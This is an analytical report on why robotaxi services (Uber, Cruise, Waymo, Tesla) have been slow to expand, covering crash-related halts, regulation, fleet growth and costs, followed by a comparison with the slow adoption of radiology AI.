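Waymo opened its Phoenix service without statistical proof of safety and then expanded slowly. Any company that does this risks a serious public failure, which can delay it by months or years. The company stops its cars, investigators look for the cause, engineers change the system, and officials may have to approve the service before it resumes. The company can also lose money and staff while it waits. A schedule that lists only engineering work doesn't allow for these delays.

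| | Uber, Tempe | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, freeways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 March 2018: a test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian | 2 October 2023: a driverless car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | 18 May 2026: seven driverless cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction |
| Halt | 19 March 2018 | 24 October 2023 | 19 May 2026 |
| Software fix | By September 2018 | November 2023 | By late July 2026 |
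| Return | 20 December 2018: tests with two people in the car, on a one-mile loop | Supervised tests from May 2024, but no driverless cars before GM withdrew its money on 10 December 2024 | From 29 July 2026: driverless rides, in Phoenix first |
| Time stopped | 9 months for supervised tests | About 7 months for supervised tests, more than 13 for driverless cars | 10 weeks for driverless freeway rides |

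### Uber in Tempe

Uber's car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and ignored her earlier positions after each switch, so it couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for another second and relied on the safety driver, who was looking down towards her phone, to act.

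Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car. It then cut this to one, which let it run more cars, and went back to two after the crash.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. In May it closed its Tempe centre, which had employed 254 safety drivers. By September, in a simulation of the crash, its software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber spent three more months on reviews, training and a new safety department before it returned to the road.

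The crash set Uber's schedule back by more than the nine months that testing was halted. When the cars returned, they were limited to a one-mile loop near the company's Pittsburgh office and a top speed of 25 mph, down from 45 mph in earlier tests. They were still confined to that loop in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. Uber also expected to need four to five years to put a full safety management system in place, and later sold its self-driving unit.

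### Cruise in San Francisco

The Cruise crash began when a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging her with it. Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November, about a month after the crash.

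Cruise's dealings with officials did more lasting harm. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. At those meetings, its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the crash but didn't mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. That afternoon Cruise sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report also left out the dragging, and Cruise didn't correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

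On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no date for their return. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as the main reasons that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order still allowed testing with safety drivers, but Cruise chose to stop all its driving nationwide. In the spring of 2024 it began driving again in Phoenix, and later in Dallas and Houston, with people at the wheel, but its driverless cars never returned. Its chief executive left, and it laid off 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News.

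Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, interviewed 88 people and found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators in the meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. This doesn't strictly contradict the law firm's finding about the meetings, because the charge was about the written report.

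Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine in the federal case, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports another $112,500 fine from a state regulator. Both fines were tiny beside the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise since 2016 (Reuters, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). The lost time cost far more than the fines. When GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, it expected the restructuring to save over $1 billion a year, so a year without a driverless service had probably cost it about that much.

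### Waymo's school buses and freeways

A serious failure doesn't always stop a service. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo updated its software a month later. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded similar violations, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and by 1 December the district had counted 20 violations, including some after the update.

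In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. A recall of a driverless fleet can be just a software update, and the cars kept carrying passengers. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says that NHTSA began a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

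Waymo did stop its freeway rides. It had offered them for only about five months when its cars began driving into construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April and five more there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to recall documents quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into*. In June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might enter one because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

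Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow. Waymo probably lost passengers because of the halt. Its weekly rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 in April to about 288,000 in July and August, according to Hubbard. The timing fits the halt, though demand may also have fallen for other reasons.

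The fix lasted about three months. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day one tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. A forecaster who assumed the first fix had solved the problem would have been wrong again by the autumn.

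### Why Waymo resumed and Cruise did not

Cruise's failure seriously injured someone, while Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the November freeway incidents. Cruise had no service left anywhere, but Waymo halted service only on freeways, so it could keep carrying passengers on city streets and paying for repairs out of a working business.

The difference in disclosure probably mattered too. Regulators who decide when a company may resume rely heavily on what it tells them, because it holds the recordings and wrote the software. After Cruise's omissions, they had less reason to accept its assurances that the fault was fixed. Waymo filed a recall that described its freeway defect, and it restored the rides within weeks. Waymo has not always cooperated, however, as its refusal in Austin shows.

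But candour might not have saved Cruise, because the DMV had also judged its cars unsafe and could have suspended the permits anyway, although perhaps for less time. GM (2024) doesn't mention the crash in its announcement, and instead cites growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. These reasons may be sincere, but the crash had made both problems worse, because Cruise had no driverless service for more than a year while Waymo expanded. Most likely, the crash and Cruise's handling of it caused the long delay, and GM then decided that catching up wasn't worth the cost.

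### Why larger fleets stop more often

A company can make its cars safer and still have more serious incidents because they drive more. If a fleet has one serious incident every M miles on average and drives m miles a week, the average gap between incidents is M/m weeks.

Suppose a fleet has one serious event every 20 million miles on average. Waymo's cars in California drove about 2.6 million miles a week in the third quarter of 2026, so at this hypothetical rate they would have a serious event about every eight weeks. A fleet five times as large would have one about every eleven days.

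To see what this does to a schedule, suppose also that one serious event in ten leads to a ten-week halt of the whole service:

| Fleet | Average gap between events | Chance of four weeks with no event | Share of time spent halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million miles a week | 7.7 weeks | 59% | 12% |
| Five times larger, same event rate | 11 days | 7% | 39% |
| Five times larger, event rate cut to a fifth | 7.7 weeks | 59% | 12% |

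A planner who relied on the small fleet's experience would allow far too little time for halts. Even if safety improved fivefold, the share of time lost would only stay the same.

NHTSA began its school-bus investigation of Waymo after a single media report. The agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

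In 2025 Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled as it put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per mile was falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But the number of incidents doesn't have to rise with mileage. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 while its mileage rose by 18%, so the rate per mile fell by about 40%. Those figures include any contact, however slight, so we can't tell from them whether the events that cause halts became rarer too.

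The simple calculation also assumes that events are independent, but a software fault can affect many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. That is how seven cars could enter closed lanes on one day. This gives the company a reason to stop the whole fleet rather than one car, whereas a human driver's mistake in a construction zone doesn't require taking other drivers off the freeway.

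In May, Fox Business's *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported Waymo's claim that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Seven failures in 10,000 would be a success rate of 99.93%. The rate on freeways may have been much lower, because many of those zones were probably on city streets. A success rate that would look excellent in a trial with a few dozen cars can produce enough failures in a large fleet to shut down part of the service.

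### Waiting for permission

Companies often blame regulators for delays, and in California they have some reason to. A company needs permits from the DMV to test and deploy driverless cars there, and separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six that had received permits to test without one, and only one, Waymo, with a permit to deploy driverless cars. These counts alone don't show whether the rules were holding the other companies back or their cars weren't ready.

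Waymo's recent expansion allows a better estimate of the delay caused by the second permit. On 21 November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area that included San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). CPUC (2026) dates its own approval to 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. But Waymo had not planned to admit its first San Diego riders until mid-2026, and in July it was still preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars there. It admitted the first riders on 1 September, 18 days after the CPUC's approval. The second permit therefore probably delayed the launch by about two months at most.

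California hasn't always been strict. The CPUC had allowed companies to expand in San Francisco without limit, over the city's objections. After the DMV suspended Cruise, the city's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) asked the CPUC to reverse its approval.

Federal rules matter most for cars without ordinary controls. They require a foot-operated brake pedal, but a manufacturer can apply for an exemption that covers up to 2,500 vehicles without a steering wheel and pedals. dpa reports that Tesla didn't apply for one for its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Instead, Tesla certified that the cars met the safety standards, as US manufacturers usually do for their own vehicles, and this led to a dispute with NHTSA. The agency opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

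That limit could seriously slow Tesla's future plans. A fleet of 2,500 is smaller than Waymo's current fleet of about 4,000, and is 1/400 of the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. But the limit can't explain why that promise failed, because Tesla could have used cars with pedals, as Waymo did when it built its service with adapted Jaguars.

### Arizona, Texas and California

State regulation was probably not the main cause of delay. Arizona has let companies operate cars with nobody inside since August 2015. Companies didn't have to apply, and the original order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix five years later, in October 2020. Brin's forecast for 2017 could have come true in Arizona without any change in the law.

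Texas is also permissive, but Waymo reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, before it opened in Austin in 2025 and in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in 2026. California got these services first despite requiring extra permits. Waymo is a Californian company and had other reasons to start near home, so this isn't a clean experiment. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of federal rules, which apply in every state. But the five-year wait in Arizona is hard to attribute to permits, and it strongly suggests that the technology was the larger obstacle.

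Companies also stop where no regulator has told them to. Uber halted its tests a week before Arizona's order. Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in November Waymo ended freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the California DMV has no authority. Waymo may have wanted to avoid further bans, but software that had just failed on California's freeways would also have been risky to keep using on Phoenix's.

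Light regulation can lengthen a schedule if it lets a company test in a way that leads to a serious crash. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the death in Tempe. We can't know whether tighter rules would have prevented it, but requiring a second person in the car would have delayed Uber much less than the crash did.

### Do people judge machines more harshly?

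A company that expects the public to accept any car safer than a human driver may underestimate how long its halts in deployment will last. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told CBS News that self-driving vehicles should meet "a higher standard". This is one expert's opinion, and weak evidence of how people react to a particular mistake. Better evidence would come from comparing reactions to a person and a machine that made the same mistake in the same place.

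On 12 January 2026, six vehicles in Austin passed a stopped school bus while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). One was an empty Waymo car, which had stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Four of the other vehicles had passed the bus before the Waymo car moved, and the fifth followed it. The NTSB opened an investigation into the Waymo car and similar incidents, and its account mentions the five ordinary drivers only as background.

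There are good reasons for this apparent double standard. Correcting Waymo's software or its instructions to remote staff changes the behaviour of thousands of cars, rather than that of one driver. The district had also reported many violations by Waymo, some after the company claimed to have fixed the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that was true, officials could reasonably ask why the violations continued.

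The Cruise crash is also ambiguous. Cruise lost its permits even though a human driver caused the first collision and fled. But Cruise's car then dragged the woman, adding to her injuries, and the company failed to tell officials plainly about the dragging.

These cases show that officials treat driverless cars differently, but they don't prove that the public is biased against machines. The effect of this treatment matters more to a forecaster than the reason for it. In November 2026, Waymo lost access to California's freeways because its cars kept entering places where people were working on the road, even though nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents and Waymo could cite 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

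## From a working service to a widespread one

In March 2026 Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week. In a country of about 340 million people, that is one ride per person every 13 years. Before most Americans can rely on driverless cars, companies have to buy many thousands of them, find places to park and charge them, hire people to clean and assist them, and prepare each new city. A forecast that only estimates when the driving will work leaves out the time these steps take.

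### What has to grow

Some of this work depends on how far the cars drive, some on how many rides they give, and some on how many cities they serve.

| What must grow | Grows mainly with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and their sensors | Rides at the busiest hour | Each car needs its own sensors and carries one group at a time |
| Charging and repairs | Miles, including empty ones | An empty car uses power and wears out too |
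| Cleaning | Rides | Passengers make most of the mess |
| Remote assistance | Miles | An empty car can get stuck too |
| Depots | Cars in each city | Cars need somewhere nearby to park and charge |
| Road tests, permits and work with local police | Cities | Each place has its own roads and officials |

A company can spread the cost of preparing a city over more rides as it adds cars there, but it has to keep paying for charging and cleaning.

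A large robotaxi fleet needs a lot of depot space. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at one site on an October afternoon. A fleet of 20,000 would need a hundred sites of that size to hold all its cars at once. Waymo could manage with fewer, since some cars are always on the road, but most of the fleet needs somewhere to park at night.

Local preparation can also continue after a launch. In a January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) listed five airports in the state where it could carry passengers and said that each airport authority typically sets its own terms. New places can expose driving faults too. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

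### Waymo's rides since 2024

Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and passed 100,000 that August, Quartz reported. It reached 250,000 in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In March 2026, the company posted a figure of 500,000, which Oh describes in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Two of Waymo's own pages are consistent with these figures. *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than a million rides a month from the spring of 2025, or about 230,000 a week, and *Advice, not control* (2026) reports over 400,000 a week in February 2026.

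Rides grew tenfold in 22 months, which is a doubling every 6.6 months on average. At that pace Waymo would have reached a million rides a week in October 2026. But the average hides a slowdown that had begun long before:

| Period | Weekly rides | Time to double at that pace | Increase in weekly rides, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
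| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |

The last column changes much less than the third, so Waymo's growth was closer to a straight line than to repeated doubling. It would have reached a million in February 2027 if it had kept doubling every 11 months, but would get there in January 2028 if it kept adding 23,000 a month. Waymo looks almost certain to miss its own target of a million by the end of 2026, which required growth to speed up.

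Since March the company has repeated "more than 500,000" or something similar. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its earnings calls in July and October. The true number is probably higher than 500,000, and California's figures give a rough idea of how much higher.

In April, Waymo's 330,400 weekly rides in California were about two-thirds of its national total. If California's share was the same in September, when it had 357,000 weekly rides, the national total was about 540,000. But Waymo had opened in several other states since April, so California's share had probably fallen. A table of fleet sizes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) suggests that about 56% of Waymo's cars were in California at the start of September. If cars elsewhere averaged as many rides as those in California, the national total was about 640,000 a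 week.

Both estimates are crude, but even the higher one only matches the old linear trend. Herger's own estimate of about 4 million rides a month would put Waymo close to its target. But that estimate includes 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, roughly what California's regulator reports for the entire state.

### Cars and cities

In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars, each providing an average of about 133 rides a week, or 19 a day. At that rate, its target of a million rides a week would take about 7,500 cars. This is close to the 8,000 it reportedly planned to have by the end of the year, so reaching the target depended on getting the cars.

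Press reports in November still put the fleet at about 4,000, but a recall that month covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall figure is firmer, though it may include some test cars or cars waiting to enter service. By that count, Waymo had added about 165 vehicles a month since February. To reach 8,000 by New Year, it would have needed another 3,500 in six weeks. The reported plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027 requires about 1,150 a month, seven times the recent pace.

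That pace isn't impossible. Carmakers routinely build far more cars than that, and Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo, while the Chinese-owned carmaker Zeekr already supplies Waymo's newer model, the Ojai. But Waymo also has to put those cars to work, and so far it has put few in its new cities. According to figures that Herger reproduces, Waymo had at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, and more than 2,600 of them were in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, where it had started. Nine cities where it had opened in 2026 had perhaps 650 between them, and four of these had only dozens each.

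Waymo has also been enlarging its existing service areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within about a week in October. A larger area lets more people use the service, but it can also leave cars further from their next passenger.

### Empty miles in California

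Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second, according to Hubbard, but its cars drove 18% more miles. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. By these figures, about 85% of the additional miles were driven without a rider, and the cars drove an average of 8.2 miles per ride, up from 6.7.

Some empty driving is unavoidable, because a car has to get to its next passenger and back to a charger. The increase is harder to explain. Waymo may have added cars faster than it found riders, or sent cars to learn new territory before opening there. The halt to freeway rides may also have left cars in the wrong places. Hubbard lists all of these as possible explanations and says there isn't enough data to distinguish between them.

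Weekly rides in September were about 24% above the average for July and August. The average ride was 4.25 miles, up from 3.93 in the second quarter. If rides kept growing at September's annual rate of 50%, they would double about every 20 months. That would be fast for an ordinary taxi company, but much slower than a forecaster would have predicted from the 2024 national figures.

### How much human help a ride needs

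Remote staff helped Waymo's Californian cars at 161,824 stops that quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. The number of these stops per hundred rides still rose from about 3.3 to 4, because the cars drove more empty miles.

A flat rate over two quarters doesn't show that the technology has stopped improving. But if the rate stays flat, Waymo will need remote staff in proportion to its mileage. In February it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At the same ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 on duty, and several times that many employees to cover nights and weekends.

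The cost of remote assistance looks manageable. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 rides. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost about 90 cents a ride. Waymo may pay less, because two of its four assistance centres are in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Sacra, a research firm, estimated Waymo's annualized revenue in February at $355 million, or about $17 a ride.

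The service depends on people, as Brooks insists, but a few assistants can support many cars. The car can reject their advice, though a US-based response team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. The calculation leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars or talk to passengers, and they may well cost more than the assistants.

The 161,824 stops may also be a small part of what the assistants do. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. If the quarterly count follows that definition, it leaves out every question that someone answers in less time. At the Californian rate, four million miles a week would produce about 117 stops an hour, so each of the 70 assistants would handle one about every 36 minutes. Either they spend much of their time waiting or they also answer many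 requests that don't count as stops. The count could also be too high, because Waymo says it can't always be certain that a car needed the help it received.

A company also has to plan for its worst hours. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages in 11 hours in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had been driving. Nearly as many stoppages occurred in all of California on an average day the following summer. After more than 96% of the stoppages during the power cut, the car drove on by itself, but staff had to retrieve the others. Keeping enough assistants on duty for a day like that would raise the cost per ride.

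### What it costs to grow

Alphabet reports Waymo's results within Other Bets, a segment that also includes an internet-access business. Infobae reports that the segment had an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on revenue of $372 million. If Waymo accounted for the entire loss and gave about 6.5 million rides, it lost roughly $300 per ride.

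That isn't the cost of giving one more ride, because other businesses contribute to the loss and much of Waymo's spending is presumably on research and on cities that don't yet have riders. Those costs would shrink per ride if the service grew, but charging and cleaning costs wouldn't shrink in the same way. Alphabet's accounts don't separate the two kinds of cost. In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was trying to become more cost-effective as it added cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

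Waymo probably has enough money to buy the cars it needs for now. It raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn. Even at $200,000 each, a deliberately high guess, the 15,500 more cars it needs to reach 20,000 would cost about $3 billion. But losses as large as those of Other Bets would use up the $21 billion in two and a half years, so its investors will eventually need to see the cost per ride fall.

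### Tesla's registered cars and its working ones

Tesla shows how misleading a fleet count can be. Texas keeps a public register of driverless vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, compared Tesla's entries with sightings from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project:

| Tesla's robotaxis in Texas, 22 September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| On the state register | 476 |
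| Matched to a number plate that someone had seen on the road | 265 |
| Seen in the previous 30 days | 179 |
| Seen carrying riders in Austin in the previous 7 days | 8 |

A company can register a car long before the car carries a passenger. By 17 November Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles, and more than 50 of its Cybercabs were parked in a lot in Dallas, where it hadn't yet launched them, according to Teslarati. Other registered cars may have been in testing or held in reserve.

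The sightings have the opposite problem, because they miss any car that nobody reports. The weekly count in Austin rose above 100 in early September, when Tesla had invited supporters to a launch event, and fell sharply after they left. Some of that change may reflect how many people were filming rather than how many cars were working. The figure of 8 also covers only one city, while the register covers the whole state.

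Mileage gives a better estimate of how many cars were in use. Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million miles without a safety monitor over about 38 weeks, or roughly 80,000 miles a week. Waymo's cars averaged about 1,300 miles a week each in February, and at that rate about 60 cars would cover Tesla's weekly mileage. Tesla's fleet was growing, so the number of cars was probably higher by October, but it was still a small fraction of the register.

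Waymo's registrations also overstate its service. It had 1,321 vehicles on the Texas register in November, but only about 500 in its four Texas cities at the start of September. Comparing the two companies by their November registrations would have put Tesla slightly ahead.

### Is growth slowing, or only uneven?

Waymo's flat year may mean that its growth is slowing because it has reached limits, such as the number of people who want a driverless taxi at the current price. Or the company may be in the early, uneven part of a much larger rise.

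California provides the best evidence of limits on growth. Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles there without giving more rides, so a shortage of cars can't have been the main problem that summer. Waymo's weekly rides had also grown by a roughly constant number each week for two years, even as it opened in more cities. If this continues, each doubling will take about twice as long as the one before.

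But the summer was a poor test, because the strong September suggests that the first freeway halt had held rides down. Waymo also got permission only in August to carry passengers in a much larger part of California, and most of its new cities have too few cars to serve many people. If it ran as many cars per square mile in Dallas or Houston as in the Bay Area, its rides could rise quickly without a launch in another city. Brooks estimates that deployment at scale will take 20 years or more, so six slow months are weak evidence.

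The second halt, in November, will make the next figures hard to interpret too. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Koopman told the New York Times that airport trips are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" and that losing freeways is a real problem for them. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides a week in early 2027, but its range is wide, from 510,000 to 880,000, and a figure near the middle would fit either explanation.

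Waiting times would be more informative, especially alongside the share of empty miles. If riders wait a long time while most cars are occupied, Waymo needs more cars, and the Hyundai deliveries should produce more rides. If waits are short and half the miles are empty, it needs more riders, and 20,000 cars would mostly add to its costs. Ride counts for parts of Phoenix or San Francisco that Waymo has served for years would also show whether demand keeps growing without new territory. California does not release rides by neighbourhood, and Waymo keeps most of its figures for other states private, so outsiders can't yet make these comparisons.

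## Radiology and software assistants as tests of the explanation

Driverless cars may be late for reasons specific to cars, such as the price of a fleet or the variety of things on the road. If the main reason is that their failures do so much harm, AI for other dangerous work should also arrive later than predicted, and AI whose mistakes do little harm should spread quickly. A dangerous use that spread quickly, or a harmless one that spread slowly, would be evidence against this explanation.

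Radiology, the diagnosis of disease from X-rays and other scans, is a good test because its errors are as dangerous as driving errors and it lacks many of driving's other difficulties. A missed tumour can kill, but the scans are already digital, and a hospital can run some of the software on an ordinary computer.

### Hinton's forecast, ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better than they did within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The ten-year period ended in late 2026.

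The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The advice has turned out badly. The number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

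The prediction about AI was more accurate. Soon after Hinton's talk, software could beat radiologists at some narrow tests. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*).

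Employment of radiologists could have risen even if AI reduced the need for them, because Americans are getting older and having more scans. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. So we also have to look at how much hospitals use AI.

### Many products, modest use

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three-quarters are for radiology. But nearly all reached the list by a streamlined route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 3 of 1,357 devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

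Use is harder to measure. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those who had begun to pilot or deploy it reported a high degree of success. Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI, said in a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA that the use of AI in American radiology "remains surprisingly low".

Some hospitals and clinics do use radiology AI heavily. SimonMed (2026), a large American imaging company, says that software in more than 200 of its centres moves X-rays with a likely fracture to the front of the queue. The average wait for a report on a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours between 2022 and 2025. This is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and waits for other X-rays also got shorter, so the software may not account for the whole drop.

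Almost all of these products are closer to driver assistance than to driverless cars, because a doctor still has to read the scan and sign the report. One exception is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It has something very like an operating domain, since the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of that damage, and the clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, the program has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist, much as a Level 4 car has to pull over.

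### Why hospitals keep a doctor in charge

Software that works well in one hospital often does worse in another. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Training images also tend to be clear cases that experts agree on, so unusual cases are scarce. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had data from just one hospital.

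Retraining on local scans can help. SimonMed says that after engineers retrained a report-writing model on more than 150,000 of the company's examinations, the share of lung nodules it found rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, while false alarms increased somewhat. But a retrained model generally needs new clearance, and each hospital has to check that it works there. Preparing a driverless service for a new city takes similar work.

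Legal liability is another obstacle. In the United States, it falls on the radiologist rather than the software company because a licensed physician has to approve the AI's findings, according to Medical Brief. Many malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a physician has reviewed. Insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once, which is also why a driverless-car company may stop its whole fleet after a fault in one car. The maker of IDx-DR addresses the liability problem by promising to compensate clinics if the program errs while used as the FDA allows.

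Hospitals also save little by removing the doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that buys AI still has to pay the doctor. It can't count on a separate payment for the software either. Medicare paid about a third of the claims for radiology AI services between 2018 and 2023 (AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*). In February 2026 a Medicare contractor proposed denying coverage in ten states for an AI analysis of brain scans (Radiology Business' *Radiology a 'case study for why AI won't replace human workers'* (2026)).

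Even perfect image-reading software would leave radiologists with plenty to do. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* claims that AI lets radiologists read 31% more X-rays an hour. The same gain across all images would free only about 8.5% of the working day. The share would be higher for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little except read scans.

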